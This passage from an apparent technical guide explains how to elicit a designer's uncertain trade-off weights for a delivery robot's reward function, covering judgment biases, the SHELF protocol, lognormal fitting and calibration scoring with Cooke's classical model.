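She can catch other errors by working out what her numbers imply. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for nine published driving rewards. Seven of them gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, and the strictest tolerated 2,000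 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

The same check works for the robot. If squeezing past people saves three seconds per trip, a *w* of 60 makes one near miss in every twenty trips an acceptable trade for the time saved. The designer may have thought 60 sounded strict until she saw this rate.

Newer studies are small but have similar results. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the hungry and thirsty agent again and asked 11 practitioners which of two rewards would train it better. The practitioners were right 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of recorded runs matches an expert's.

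In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the alignment score, and 20% when they hadn't. Only five people worked without the score, and the standard error on their 20% was 20 points. One perfect reward and four useless ones would produce the same average and standard error. The score probably helps, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

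### Weights that depend on the question

Decision analysts have found several ways people misjudge weights even when their list of objectives is complete. One is insensitivity to range. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights far too little when ranges change. For example, when the robot moves to the quieter district, the rescaled weight on near misses should fall from 180 to 60. If the designer still feels that safety deserves 180, her implied *w* has tripled even though she hasn't changed her mind. Gregory Fischer reported in 1995 that people do better when they trade one attribute directly against another, which is a good reason to ask designers about *w* in seconds rather than about "importance".

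In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) set a plausible range for each feature, construct hypothetical outcomes within those ranges, and ask for preferences between pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. This method produced better reward functions than asking a language model to write one directly. Giving the model a very detailed description of the objective often helped no more than giving it no description.

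People also give an objective more total weight when someone splits it into parts, as Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988. This seems to happen partly because people drift towards equal weights. The designer, asked to divide 100 points between delay and near misses, might give 50 to each. If the interviewer lists near misses with adults, children and cyclists separately, the designer might give 25 to each of the four items, which raises the total for safety from 50 points to 75.

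Probabilities have the same problem. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people spread probability too evenly over whatever categories the analyst offers. If the interviewer offers four ranges for *w*, three of them below 150, the designer may put close to three quarters of her probability below 150 for that reason alone. The interviewer can check for this by asking again on another day using different ranges.

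In reward code, splitting often appears as double counting. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, and so counts the same damage twice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly advises people who write grading criteria for language models to drop a general criterion if a more specific one already covers it.

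Equal weights sometimes work well. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that they often predict outcomes such as students' grades about as well as carefully fitted weights. But his predictors mostly rose and fell together, whereas reducing delay increases near misses, so a wrong weight makes the robot take a different street. In the moon lander task, the standard weights differ so much in size that equal ones don't work.

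Finally, anchoring pulls people's estimates towards a starting number, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of United Nations members that were African, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%.

An experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) is closer to the designer's problem because it concerned values. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered roughly 60% to 110% more than students with low ones, though later experiments have found weaker effects. The students still agreed on which goods were worth more, so consistency checks can miss this kind of error.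 The designer might sensibly rate a near miss with a child as twice as bad as one with an adult, but choose numbers for both that are too close to the 60 in her draft.

A team can test for anchoring by giving designers different starting values and checking whether their answers shift toward those values. It's better still to get the first answer before anyone mentions a starting value.

### Ranges that are too narrow

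The biases in weights mostly shift the centre of the prior, while overconfidence affects its spread. The laboratory evidence for overconfidence is strong. In a 1969 study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time. The truth fell outside about 40% of them, and training with feedback only cut the misses by about half. In many later experiments, ranges that people call 90% certain contain the answer about half the time or less. People do proportionally no better with 80% ranges. When finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for stock market returns, the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

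Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow contains the truth about 49% of the time, which is close to the rate observed in the experiments. If the designer's range of 30 to 200 were too narrow by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, it should have run from about 7 to 830.

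There are several explanations for why people give ranges that are too narrow, and more than one may be true. People might start from a best guess and adjust too little, though this fits badly with evidence that ranges tend to widen when people are also asked for their best guess. Peter Juslin and his colleagues proposed that people remember a handful of cases and assume the world varies no more than those cases do. For example, a designer who has watched forty deliveries has probably not seen the worst ones, so their range may leave them out.

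Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster offered a social explanation, that people prefer to be informative. Their participants mostly preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it. A designer who answers "somewhere between 7 and 830" may worry about sounding incompetent. Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem, because experts' ranges tend to be closer to the truth but also narrower.

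Participants in these experiments answered questions about facts, whereas the designer is forecasting her own later judgment. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) found some evidence that people are overconfident in forecasts about themselves too. In surveys of more than 19,000 people, participants predicted less change in their personalities, values and tastes over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten. Ten years is much longer than a six-week review, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the finding gives the team no reason to expect designers' ranges for *w* to be wide enough. Different question formats can widen the ranges, and seed questions can show whether they are still too narrow.

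### Defending one's own design

These are all cognitive biases, which affect people who are honestly trying to answer. A motivational bias shifts someone's answer towards what she would like to be true, whether or not she notices. If the company won't launch the robot unless it beats a rival's delivery times, the designer has a reason to give a low *w*. If she has spent three months tuning the draft, she has a reason to conclude that 60 was about right.

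People overvalue what they make themselves. In an experiment by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Ariely (2012), people who had folded paper animals bid about 23 cents for their own, while others bid about 5 cents for the same ones. A reward function is likely to involve more pride and money than the paper animals, which had no bearing on anyone's career.

Better questions and practice can reduce anchoring or widen a range that is too narrow, but they do little when a designer understands the question and has a reason to distort her answer. In that case, the team has to change her incentives or ask someone who has no stake in the launch.

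To tell whether a designer's narrow ranges have a cognitive cause or come from defending her work, the interviewer can have two designers assess each other's drafts as well as their own. If her ranges are equally narrow for both drafts, the cause is probably cognitive. If she is certain about the 60 in her own draft but doubtful about the 90 in her colleague's, she may be defending her work, or she may know her own robot better. The team can't be sure which until it has scored both sets of ranges.

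## Running an elicitation session with one designer

An elicitation session applies the remedies for these errors in a fixed order, which here mostly follows SHELF, the Sheffield protocol. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF for groups of experts who discuss their differences, but they write on the SHELF website that it also suits a single expert "with only trivial modification". With one designer there is no group discussion, so the session becomes an interview. The interviewer should understand probability and have no stake in the launch.

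### Before the first number

The interviewer begins by collecting the evidence in one document. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) recommends this because people give more weight to recent evidence and to evidence they gathered themselves. The robot's designer may remember one alarming afternoon at the school gate better than four hundred uneventful trips. The document might contain near-miss counts for each street, complaints, injury records and delivery times. She should read a draft before the session and add anything missing.

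Morgan and colleagues report a worry that dossiers make experts feel they are being tested on whether they match the evidence. It helps to tell the designer that the session is about her own opinion, which may reasonably differ from the evidence. The dossier should also leave out the draft reward, even though she will remember the 60 anyway.

Next the designer lists her objectives. The interviewer warns her that most people list fewer than half of theirs. When she runs out of ideas, the interviewer offers category headings such as pedestrians, customers, residents, property and the law. Suppose she then adds noise at night and blocked wheelchair ramps. Each addition is another weight to ask about, and a full set of questions for ten weights would take days.

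O'Hagan describes a shortcut from the European Food Safety Authority. The team writes down a best estimate and a rough margin for every quantity, then runs the model repeatedly, moving one quantity at a time to each end of its margin. If changing the weight on noise sends the robot down different streets, the team asks the designer separate questions about that weight. Otherwise, the rough margin is good enough.

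The interviewer and the designer then agree in writing on what each question means. They might define *w* as "the extra delay to one parcel, in seconds, that you will judge, at the end of your six-week review, to be as bad as one near miss". They attach the definition of a near miss and a list of the streets covered.

Practice questions come last. Designers need them because few people are used to thinking in quantiles. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), guidance from the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes a trial in which four analysts estimated the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford. The analysts generally struggled at first to understand what the interviewer wanted when asking for quartiles. In *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies*, a study of heather growing,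 trainers asked experts for 90% ranges on questions with known answers. After each round, the experts compared their ranges with the answers and discussed what had caused their errors.

The trainers also taught the "equivalent bet". If the designer says she is 95% sure that *w* is below 240, the interviewer lets her choose between winning £100 if *w* is below 240 and winning £100 if she draws a white ball from a bag in which 95 of the 100 balls are white. If she prefers the bag, she is less than 95% sure, and she should raise the 240 until she has no preference between the two bets.

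### Question formats

In SHELF, the expert first gives her limits, which are low and high values she would be very surprised to see *w* fall outside. The interviewer then challenges them, for example by asking whether she would assume somebody had made a mistake if her review ended and the notes recorded a *w* just above her upper limit. If she can imagine the figure being right, the limit is too low. She then gives her median, the value that *w* is equally likely to fall above or below, and finally her quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The interviewer never suggests a number. The limits may anchor her median, but O'Hagan expects their effects to roughly cancel because they lie on either side of it.

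To find the lower quartile, Dstl's interviewer asks the expert to move a divider until she would be equally happy to bet £10 that the value is below the divider or that it is between the divider and the median. To avoid confusing people, Dstl's script has the interviewer ask for the "most likely" value and record the answer as the median. This is a mistake, because the two can be very different when the distribution is lopsided. In the curve fitted to the designer's answers below, the median is 60 seconds but the most likely value is about 30.

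Some evidence supports asking about each limit separately. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* that Soll and Klayman found people were less overconfident when they gave two limits, each with 90% confidence, than when they gave a single 80% range. This is probably because people searched their memories twice, once for reasons the number might be low and once for reasons it might be high. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight.

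Other protocols, including Cooke's, usually ask for extreme quantiles such as the 5% and 95% points. O'Hagan thinks it unwise to rely on these because people don't distinguish well between "95% sure" and "almost sure". He asked people on a training course how long a taxi to Heathrow might take. Some first had to name a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, though this was one small sample.

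Asking for quartiles means the designer doesn't have to judge small probabilities. The designer's errors may also be in the safer direction, since Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which people's 50% ranges were too wide, their 70% ranges about right and their 90% ranges too narrow. But quartiles give no direct information about extreme values of *w*, so the tails depend on the curve the analyst fits.

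A third format is SHELF's roulette method. The interviewer divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert distributes chips among them in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Morgan and colleagues found that many drug-trial elicitations used this method, which has a reputation there for being intuitive. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports experiments on a similar format, in which people gave a probability to every interval across the whole range. This format did better than ordinary 90% ranges, and people who had used it later considered a wider range of values when they answered ordinary questions.

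O'Hagan still prefers quartiles, or tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts. People tend to spread chips too evenly and are tempted to arrange them in a nice shape. When he asked the people on the same training course to forecast China's Olympic medals, they gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one bin and 10.4% when it was split into two. Spreading chips too evenly might offset some of a designer's overconfidence, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to be the same size.

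### The four-step question

In the usual three-point question, the interviewer sets a confidence level, such as 80%, and the expert has to find limits to match. In the four-step question, the expert instead gives a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, and then states how confident she is that the true value lies between the limits.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the format in three studies. In the first two, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

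This was much better than experts had done in earlier research, but those experts had answered different questions. A more useful comparison comes from the second and third studies, where the four-step format did better than the three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. With only 58 people in the two studies, the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, or from almost no benefit to a very large one.

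Mandel and colleagues tested whether asking for the limits before the best guess helps. They gave the four questions to 550 members of the public in three experiments, with the best guess either first or last. The order didn't significantly affect the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the truth. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time. Asking for the limits first made the best guesses slightly more accurate, so the interviewer might as well use that order, but it probably won't correct overconfidence.

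The four-step format also has a gap. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* points out, it doesn't define "best guess" as a mean, median or mode, and it doesn't ask how the remaining probability divides between the two sides of the range. The answers therefore don't determine a distribution. Analysts commonly rescale them to a standard confidence level by a simple rule. With best guess *B*, limits *L* and *U*, stated confidence *C* and desired confidence *S*, the new limits are

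lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Rescaling a designer's interval to a higher confidence level can give a trade-off rate *w* the wrong sign. Suppose the designer gives a lowest value of 20 seconds, a highest of 180 and a best guess of 60, with 50% confidence in the interval. Rescaling to 90% gives a lower limit of −12 seconds, which would mean that near misses are good. Rescaling the logarithm of *w* instead keeps the limit positive.

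A designer who finds it unnatural to give numbers might do better with comparisons. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised tool that works out a range from a person's repeated choices. In four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight formats that asked for values directly.

### Fitting a curve

When first asked, the designer put *w* between 30 and 200 seconds. After reading the dossier and considering each limit separately, she gives 15, 60 and 240 seconds as her 5%, 50% and 95% points. The analyst has to turn these three numbers into a full distribution.

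An ordinary bell curve won't work. If it is centred on 60 and matches the 240, it gives a 29% chance that *w* is negative. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on the logarithm of *w*, allows only positive values and suits people who think in ratios. Her answers fit it exactly, because 60 is four times 15 and 240 is four times 60. The 95% point of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the spread on the log scale is

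σ = ln(240/60) / 1.645 = 0.84

and the mean is

60 × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 86 seconds

The mean is well above her best guess because high values of *w* can be much further from 60 than low ones. If the weight on a second of delay is fixed, a robot that maximises its average reward will act as though *w* were 86. It will not take a shortcut that saves 70 seconds and causes one near miss, although it would if *w* were 60. The analyst should calculate the mean instead of asking her for it. Dstl describes an experiment in which people who saw a highly skewed set of numbers judged the median fairly well but placed the mean too close to it.

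The format can matter as much as the fitting. The answers below are invented, but the same designer could plausibly give any of them.

| Format | Her answers, in seconds | Log-scale spread | Implied 5% and 95% points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% points | 15, 60, 240 | 0.84 | 15 and 240 |
| Quartiles and median | 40, 60, 90 | 0.60 | 22 and 161 |
| Twenty chips | 3 below 30, 7 from 30 to 60, 7 from 60 to 120, 3 above 120 | 0.67 | 20 and 180 |
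| Four-step | 20 to 180, best guess 60, 70% confident | 1.06 | 10 and 343 |

If she has time for two formats, the interviewer can show her both results and ask which set of limits she would defend.

Her answers may also fit several families of curve. Dstl's list of the curves in SHELF includes the log Student-t, which resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails. For quartiles of 40 and 90 seconds and a median of 60, a lognormal puts the 99% point at about 243 seconds, while a log Student-t with three degrees of freedom puts it at about 670. The log Student-t also has an infinite mean, so a robot maximising its average reward would accept any delay to avoid even a tiny chance of a near miss. The analyst can prevent this by cutting the curve off at the designer's upper limit. SHELF recommends comparing several families, but Morgan and colleagues found that only one of 41 publications reported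 doing so.

### Feedback and revision

Dstl's interviewer shows the expert the 5% and 95% points of the fitted curve and asks why the true value is unlikely to be that small or that large. A designer will probably find it easier to judge what the robot would do. The lognormal curve gives a 32% chance that *w* is above 90 and that she will decide against the school-gate shortcut, which she may find reasonable.

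The lower end is harder to accept. If squeezing past people saves three seconds per trip, a *w* of 15 makes one near miss in every five trips a fair exchange. The interviewer asks, "Is there really a one in twenty chance that you'll approve of a robot like that, or a worse one, after six weeks of footage?"

If she says no, she might raise her 5% point to 30. The three answers would then no longer fit a lognormal, because 60 is twice 30 but a quarter of 240. O'Hagan solved a similar problem, in a forecast of long-term illness among the elderly, by shifting the starting point of the curve. His experts didn't mind that the shifted curve ruled out any fall of more than 2%. Here, the same shift would rule out every *w* below 24 seconds, and the learner could not infer a lower value from any amount of feedback.

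It is better to ask whether her median still holds, since 60 may have been too low for the same reason as 15. A median of 85 would fit a lognormal almost exactly, but the interviewer shouldn't steer her towards it for that reason. She might instead keep 15, perhaps because most near misses involve adults who barely look up. The calculations below assume she does.

### Two trade-off rates

The designer also needs a rate for blocked wheelchair ramps, *v*, which is the delay she would accept to avoid blocking a ramp once. The two rates may be connected, so a separate distribution for each is not enough. If the review makes her more cautious in general, both will rise.

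Even statisticians are bad at estimating correlations directly, so SHELF uses a concordance probability, the chance that both quantities turn out above their medians or both below. If the rates are unrelated, it is 50%. Say she answers 70%. Under a Gaussian copula, which joins the two distributions as if they came from a pair of correlated bell curves, the correlation on the log scale is

ρ = sin(π × (0.70 − 0.50)) ≈ 0.59

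This affects what the robot learns. Let *v* have a median of 120 seconds and the same spread as *w*. If feedback shows that *w* is about 139, one standard deviation above its median on the log scale, the median of *v* rises to about 197, even without any feedback about ramps. If the team treats the rates as independent, the median of *v* stays at 120.

With three or more rates, her answers can contradict each other. If *w* and *v* fall on the same side of their medians 90% of the time, and so do *v* and the rate for noise, then *w* and the rate for noise must do so at least 80% of the time. If she answers 60% for that last pair, at least one of her three answers is wrong. O'Hagan considers this kind of fitting unreliable beyond four or five related quantities and notes that there is essentially no research on which questions about pairs people answer best.

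He also describes elaboration, which avoids the problem by replacing related quantities with unrelated ones. For example, the interviewer could ask how many near misses are as bad as one blocked ramp. If learning *w* wouldn't change her answer, the designer can give separate distributions for *w* and this ratio, and the analyst multiplies *w* by the ratio to get *v*. When no such ratio exists, the extension method lets her give a distribution for one quantity conditional on another. O'Hagan lists this method among the additions to SHELF in *Welcome to SHELF v4*.

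### Objectives nobody has listed

Even with good prompts, the list of objectives will probably be incomplete. The interviewer can ask the designer, "How likely are you to add an objective to today's list by the end of your review?" The designer answers with a probability, which the team can later check.

The designer's probability for objectives not on the list will probably be too low. In a 1978 experiment that O'Hagan recounts, Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Some saw seven categories of reasons. Others saw only the first three, with everything else under "all other problems", and gave those three higher probabilities. People apparently neglect causes that nobody names. The interviewer can therefore ask separately about new objectives concerning residents, customers, animals and so on. But splitting a category tends to inflate its total,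 as the medal forecasts suggest, so it's sensible to ask both ways and treat the two answers as a range.

If she settles on 30%, the team has to include that probability in the prior. One option is to add measurable features that she has not listed, such as how close the robot passes to doorways, and to give each one a large probability of having zero weight. With ten unrelated features, a 3.5% chance of a non-zero weight for each gives a 30% chance that at least one matters. Feedback can then raise any of these weights. This doesn't cover objectives that the robot's sensors don't record, so the designer still has to watch the footage.

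The team might also allow for the possibility that her range for *w* is badly wrong. Statisticians do this with a robust mixture, which combines the elicited prior with a much vaguer one. If 10% of the probability goes to a lognormal with the same median of 60 but a log-scale spread of 2, the chance that *w* exceeds 600 rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the mean rises from 86 to 121. The robot would now avoid the school-gate shortcut, which saves 90 seconds, because of a component that nobody elicited. The team should therefore show the designer the consequences of the mixture as well as those of her own curve.

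### Software and the written record

Three current packages cover different parts of this work. *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2026) provides the standard SHELF fitting, with feedback on the fitted probabilities and percentiles. The SHELF apps also cover pairs of quantities. This is probably enough for a designer who gives direct answers about *w*.

elicito, the simulation package from 2025, is more useful when she would rather predict which trips she will prefer. Bockting and Bürkner designed it to combine such predictions with direct answers about parameters, though Bockting lists validation on complex real cases as future work.

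*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) is a package for clinical trials that fits six families of curve, builds robust mixtures and writes a report justifying the prior. Its defaults need checking. In Penn's example, a 20% vague component increases the standard deviation of a patient response rate from 0.10 to 0.456. This implies that the vague component has a standard deviation of about 1, but a distribution confined to values between 0 and 1 can't have one above 0.5, so the mixture includes impossible response rates. For the robot, a similar default could give some probability to a negative *w*.

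The written record should contain the dossier, the exact questions, all the designer's answers (including those she later changed), her reasons, and the families of curves the analyst tried. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) advises drug companies to keep the code, software versions and random seeds for computed priors, and the team should do the same. Reasons are easy to forget, as O'Hagan's record of the illness forecast shows. He admits that it omits both his challenge to a probability that looked too low and the experts' reasons for keeping it, so a reader would rightly doubt the number.

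### Signs of a failed session

A designer who revises nothing after feedback may have been right the first time, or she may be tired and agreeing with everything. The interviewer can check by showing her a deliberately wrong curve, such as one with a 5% point of 40, and seeing whether she objects.

A symmetric range is another warning sign. Morgan and colleagues report that some experts feel a symmetric distribution is "required" because they saw so many bell curves in statistics courses. The interviewer should check whether the range is symmetric around the median in ratio as well as in distance, and should ask what would have to happen for *w* to be very high, and then very low. The two scenarios are unlikely to be equally probable at exactly the same distance from the median.

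A few round numbers are harmless, but they can mean that the designer picked a convenient figure without thinking about it. The robot designer's answers are a quarter of a minute, one minute and four minutes. Each is four times the one before, and the middle one matches the 60 in her draft. She may believe them, since people do think in minutes. The interviewer can check by waiting a week and asking how many near misses would be as bad as a ten-minute delay. If she says ten, she is at least consistent. If she says five, her answer implies that *w* is 120, and she probably copied her original 60 from the draft.

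## Testing whether a designer's stated uncertainty is calibrated

A designer can pass all these checks, answer carefully and consistently, and still give ranges that are too narrow. To find out whether she does, the team has to compare many of her ranges with the true values. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s for experts answering questions of fact.

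The method uses seed questions whose answers the team can check, such as how many seconds the robot will wait on average at the school crossing next week. The designer gives 5%, 50% and 95% points for each question, as she did for *w*.

### Scoring the answers

Her three points divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If she is calibrated, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in each outer bin and a 45% chance of falling in each inner one. Over 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose the actual counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight of the 20 true values fall outside her 90% ranges.

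To measure the mismatch, Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, uses a quantity called relative information. With *s* for the observed share of true values in each bin and *p* for the expected share, it is

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s / p)

This is zero when the shares match exactly. Each outer bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and each inner bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122, for a total of 0.311. Cooke then multiplies the total by twice the number of questions, giving 40 × 0.311 = 12.45.

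If a calibrated person answered a large number of independent questions, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability that such a person would get 12.45 or more through bad luck is about 0.006. This p-value is the designer's statistical accuracy score.

A score near zero is strong evidence of poor calibration, but differences between high scores mean little. A calibrated person's score is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so a designer who scores 0.9 hasn't clearly done better than one who scores 0.4.

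The accuracy score also falls when someone's answers tend to be too high or too low. If all 20 true values were inside the designer's ranges but 15 of them were above her medians, she would score only 0.024. The score penalizes overly wide ranges much less. If all 20 true values were inside her ranges, ten on each side of her medians, she would score 0.24, however wide the ranges were.

Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains everyone's answers and the true value, then extends it at both ends, usually by 10%. Suppose this gives an interval of 0 to 120 seconds for the school crossing. If the designer's three points are 20, 30 and 40 seconds, her four bins take up 17%, 8%, 8% and 67% of the interval. Her information score for the question is the relative information of her probabilities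 with respect to these widths:

0.05 ln(0.05/0.17) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.08) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.08) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.67) ≈ 1.33

(The sum uses unrounded widths.) A colleague whose points are 10, 30 and 50 seconds has a range twice as wide and scores 0.75. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions. The scores depend on the other people's answers, so they can't be compared between studies.

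The combined score is the accuracy score multiplied by the information score. Suppose the colleague's four bins contained 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values, which gives her an accuracy score of 0.83. Suppose also that the information scores above are typical of all 20 questions. The colleague's combined score is then 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.62, while the designer's is 0.006 × 1.33 = 0.008. The designer's narrow ranges raise her information score, but far too little to offset her low accuracy score. In practice, accuracy largely determines the combined score because it varies much more between people than information does.

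Anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets a combined score of zero, as the designer would with a cut-off of 0.05. Cooke includes the cut-off because it guarantees that, over a long enough series of questions, people maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, and analysts usually choose the value that gives the best-scoring combination of experts. When a team has only one designer, there is no one to weight, and only the accuracy score matters.

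### How little five or ten questions can tell

In each row of this table, 40% of the true values fall outside the designer's 90% ranges.

| Seed questions | True values in the four bins | Statistic | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 3.45 | 0.33 |

The same miss rate that is strong evidence of overconfidence over 20 questions is not significant at the usual 5% level over ten. Luck matters even more with five questions. A designer whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of missing no more than once, as a calibrated designer usually would. With ten questions that chance drops to 5%, but a calibrated designer will miss two or more 26% of the time, so the two are still easy to confuse.

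The chi-square curve is also only an approximation, and Nane and Cooke (2024) acknowledge in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that it isn't very good for small sets of questions. Calleo (2026) simulated calibrated experts with ten independent questions each in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that 2.9% scored below 0.05, when 5% should have, so the test is slightly lenient at this size. Even with 30 independent questions, the test caught only 65% of simulated experts whose ranges were 65% of the correct width, but 96% of those whose ranges were half the correct width.

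With so few questions, it is also hard to correct the designer's ranges. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that miss 40% of the time need to be about 1.95 times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, this would stretch her range for *w* from 15–240 seconds to roughly 4–900 seconds. But someone who misses eight times in 20 could plausibly have a long-run miss rate anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the right factor could be from about 1.3 to 3.5. The correction also assumes that she is as overconfident about *w* as she is about waiting times at crossings.

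### How experts have scored

Cooke has collected the results of 49 studies done since 2006, on subjects including volcanoes, air traffic control and food prices after Brexit. They involved 530 experts, who answered between 7 and 21 seed questions about their own fields. If all the experts had been calibrated, about 95% would have had an accuracy score above 0.05. Only 140 (26%) did. In most of the studies, one or two experts scored that high. The best expert's accuracy score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

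The failures were mostly due to overconfidence. Nane and Cooke plotted where the true value fell within the expert's distribution for 6,761 forecasts from these studies, and the true values clustered at the lowest and highest percentiles.

These professionals usually had an analyst's help, and they answered questions about subjects they had worked on for years. A designer's knowledge of her robot seems comparable, so without evidence to the contrary a team should expect her 90% ranges to be too narrow. The 26% pass rate may overstate how many of the experts were well calibrated, because many studies asked only ten questions and an overconfident person can easily pass a test that short.

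### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters and many other researchers use proper scoring rules instead. A rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating their real beliefs. The simplest example is the Brier score for yes-or-no events. Its original form is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

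Suppose the designer believes there is a 70% chance that she will reject a certain trip after her review. If she says 70%, her expected score is

0.7 × 2 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 2 × 0.7² = 0.42

The designer's expected penalty rises to 0.50 whether she says 90% to sound decisive or 50% to sound cautious. She therefore does best by being honest, even on a single question. Cooke's score rewards honesty only over a long series of questions.

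Nane and Cooke argue that rewarding honesty isn't the same as rewarding quality. They imagine two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, saying 5% on a hundred days, 15% on another hundred, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is poorly calibrated, because it rains on only one of the hundred days in each group below 50% and on 99 in each group above. Yet her average Brier score is 0.18, far better than the calibrated forecaster's 0.34.

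I would not hold this against the Brier score in general, because anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster.

The Brier score is a single average, so it can't show whether someone scored well because she was calibrated or because she was good at telling the cases apart. A reward learner uses the designer's probabilities as stated, so a prior from someone who was only good at telling the cases apart would mislead it. A team that uses the Brier score should therefore report the two parts separately.

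Proper scoring rules exist for ranges too. For a 90% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus 20 times how far the true value falls outside it. If the designer says 20 to 40 seconds and the answer is 35, she scores 20. If the answer is 45, she scores 120. Because the score is in seconds, the team can't sensibly add it to her score on a question about the number of near misses. The classical model avoids this problem by counting how many true values fall in each bin.

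Nane and Cooke also developed a unitless version of the continuous ranked probability score with an exact probability distribution, which may make it more suitable for small sets of questions. But it gives a true value at the 40th percentile of someone's distribution the same score as one at the 60th, so a designer whose medians were always too low could pass. This is a serious weakness here because a designer who anchors on her draft reward may make that mistake.

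### Objections to seed questions

Critics have several objections to the classical model, starting with the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers to 16 seed questions fell within 20 experts' distributions. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between the experts explained less than 2%. On two of the questions, the true value fell at the 94th percentile on average, so almost everyone had guessed too low. The same experts could have scored quite differently on other questions.

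The 2% understates how much the experts differed, because it compares only their average percentiles. An overconfident expert who misses too high as often as too low has the same average as a calibrated one. Still, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that opponents of the method think stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. Hanea and colleagues themselves hold that past performance can be a useful guide to future performance.

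Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. For each of 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

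This is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others across a set of questions, but it doesn't show that the differences would last until the following month. An expert who was tired throughout her session would answer every question badly, and this would appear in the shuffling test as a real difference between her and her colleagues.

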